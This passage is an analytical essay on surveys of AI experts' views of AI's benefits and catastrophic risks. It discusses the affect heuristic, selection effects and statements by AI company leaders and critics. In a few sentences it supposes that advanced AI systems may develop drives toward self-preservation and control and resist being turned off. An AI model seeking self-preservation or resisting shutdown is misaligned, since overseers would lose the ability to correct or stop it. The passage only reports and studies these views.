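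The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

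The closest measure of enthusiasm in Field's survey is when people wanted AGI, since he did not ask how much good they thought AI would do. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. The affect heuristic predicts this result, because it implies that more enthusiastic people will see less danger. But the influence could also run the other way, since people who believe they can always turn AI off have less reason to wait for AGI.

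Some of the calm in the survey comes from a third source, which is doubt about how far AI will get.

| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The industry engineers were the most inclined to think the risks overstated, but they also had the least faith that existing methods would produce AGI. Hopes for superhuman AI therefore don't seem to have blinded them to its dangers. The safety researchers were the most worried and thought existing methods the most promising. Both groups were small, though. The averages are consistent with about 14 people in industry and only seven safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship he also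 took part in.

Field found that the experts who worried least were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than people) fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. He suggests that scepticism about the dangers may come more from not having read the research than from disagreeing with it.

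That would fit Yudkowsky's account of his own change of mind, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people already worried about AI are the most likely to read the arguments for worrying. And the most worried experts knew slightly less than the rest about ordinary machine learning, so they weren't better informed about AI in general.

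Field randomly assigned participants one of four texts to read. Three warned about advanced technology, including a vivid account of where AI could soon lead, and the fourth was a news article about blocking the malicious use of AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but only 87 people reached this part of the study, and the data were too weak to show that any text had a real effect. None of the texts described only the benefits of AI, so the experiment can't show whether good news makes AI seem safer to experts.

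Even in this divided group, some people don't fit neatly into one camp. 
While 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have believed both.

### Two newer surveys

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, found much more alarm about the near future. If the world carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. However, the definition of catastrophe was fairly broad and included outcomes far less severe than human extinction, such as a financial loss of more than $100 billion. The experts rated risks in detail but not benefits.

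Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a small Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. In the poll, 48.5% said AI's long-run effect on humanity would be fairly or very good, and about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. If the same people answered both questions, at least 12% of them were both hopeful about the long run and worried about the next five years. That is about a quarter of the hopeful group, and the true share could be much higher.

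### What leaders, employees and critics say

Public statements can show that someone can see AI as both beneficial and dangerous, and how people who hold both views explain themselves. They can't establish how common this combination is, because people choose what to say and journalists choose whom to quote.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written long essays on both the benefits and the dangers of AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that most people underestimate both how good AI could be and how bad its risks could be. He thought AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is about the dangers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he called for slower AI development on 12 September and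 that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

Amodei is close to the opposite of the enthusiast in Yudkowsky's chapter. He expects about as much from AI as anyone does, yet he also sees danger in it and is building it anyway. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all mentioned a chance of doom of roughly 10% to 25% while their companies continued developing AI. If leaders like these have misjudged anything, it is probably not because their hopes kept them from seeing the danger. They may have decided that the benefits justify the gamble, or that somebody worse would build AI if they did not.

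Many of their employees are worried too. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that week, saw AI's danger in the same ability that would make it useful, and warned of systems that could soon "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight".

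Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI could improve almost everything people care about. He considered the fear that AI would decide to kill us a category error, because he saw AI as code that people own and control, not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival. But he accepted that AI would help criminals.

In his essay, Andreessen looks like a textbook case of the affect heuristic, because he rates AI's benefit as very high and its risk of catastrophe as very low. But he gives a reason for his calm, which is roughly the "controllable tool" view that Field found among experts. He could have reached that view by thinking about how software works and only then become an enthusiast, or he could be so fond of technology that any argument for its safety seems convincing. The essay doesn't show whether the view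 or the enthusiasm came first, and Yudkowsky's memory of his own early calm can't settle that question in his case either.

A third group doubts both the promised benefits and the predicted catastrophe. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of paradise and of extinction as two forms of the same hype. Some of Field's respondents had similar doubts. One thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, but that people could certainly use them for tasks they aren't suited to, such as directly controlling a vehicle. Another worried more about evil corporations using AI unethically than about an evil AI.

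These critics fit the affect heuristic for some kinds of risk but not others. They rate both AI's benefits and its danger of causing extinction as low, which is the reverse of Amodei's view and doesn't fit the heuristic. But they also see plenty of everyday harm and little benefit, as the heuristic predicts for people who dislike AI. A survey that asked about "risk" without specifying the kind might count them among the most worried.

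### Who answers, and who works in AI

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part in its survey, and 10% did in 2024. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong views, and they found no sign of a large bias. Portfolio says the 2024 survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at conferences than they used to.

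The answer can change greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to a slightly altered version of the extinction question from the audience of a Harvard event on that subject. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The sample for the 12 interviews that SMARTmania describes is also unrepresentative, because Palisade Research, the organization behind them, found people through its own contacts and got a disproportionate number from safety teams.

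Choosing a career in AI is a less obvious kind of selection. Finucane and colleagues thought that society weeds out activities with high risk and low benefit, and career choice filters people in a similar way. If students with low hopes for AI and high fears of it avoid the field, those who enter with higher hopes will also tend to have greater fears, even if hope and fear were unrelated among all the students.

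This would weaken or hide an inverse relationship among experts, even if feelings strongly shaped their judgments. It may partly explain why the correlation in the German survey was weaker among experts than among the public, and it makes it less surprising that many researchers hold both views. The effect should be especially strong in safety teams, because people who fear extinction but have no hope of doing any good have little reason to apply. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the danger.

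Financial interests make company leaders' statements about danger harder to interpret. A warning that AI could end the world also implies that the company's product is extremely powerful, and it may lead to rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet. Investors benefit more obviously from denying the danger. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In a post included in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives tone down their fears in the press to sound sensible. He had just given up his job, which makes him more credible about his own fears than about other people's.

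### Belief in AI's power

Different beliefs about how powerful AI will become, rather than different feelings about it, could explain why Amodei and Coxon expect both great benefits and great dangers while the critics expect neither. The AI Impacts surveys offer slight evidence for this. Between 2022 and 2023, the average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and they became slightly less inclined to expect extreme outcomes of either kind. If they had just warmed to AI, the probability they gave to an extremely good outcome should have risen by the same amount. The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the two original ones gave much the same answers as the others.

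The expected dates fit the prediction less well. Between those two surveys, the expected arrival of machines that outdo people at everything moved 13 years closer, but the average estimate of the chance of extinction barely changed. Expecting powerful AI soon may be different from expecting it to transform the world.

Hoping for good from AI is also different from believing it will be powerful, as Andreessen's essay shows. But the leaders of the top AI companies expect faster progress than the median expert does, according to Portfolio, and the 10% to 25% risk that three of them have mentioned is no lower than the median researcher's 10%. Among these few people at least, high expectations for AI do not come with low estimates of its danger.
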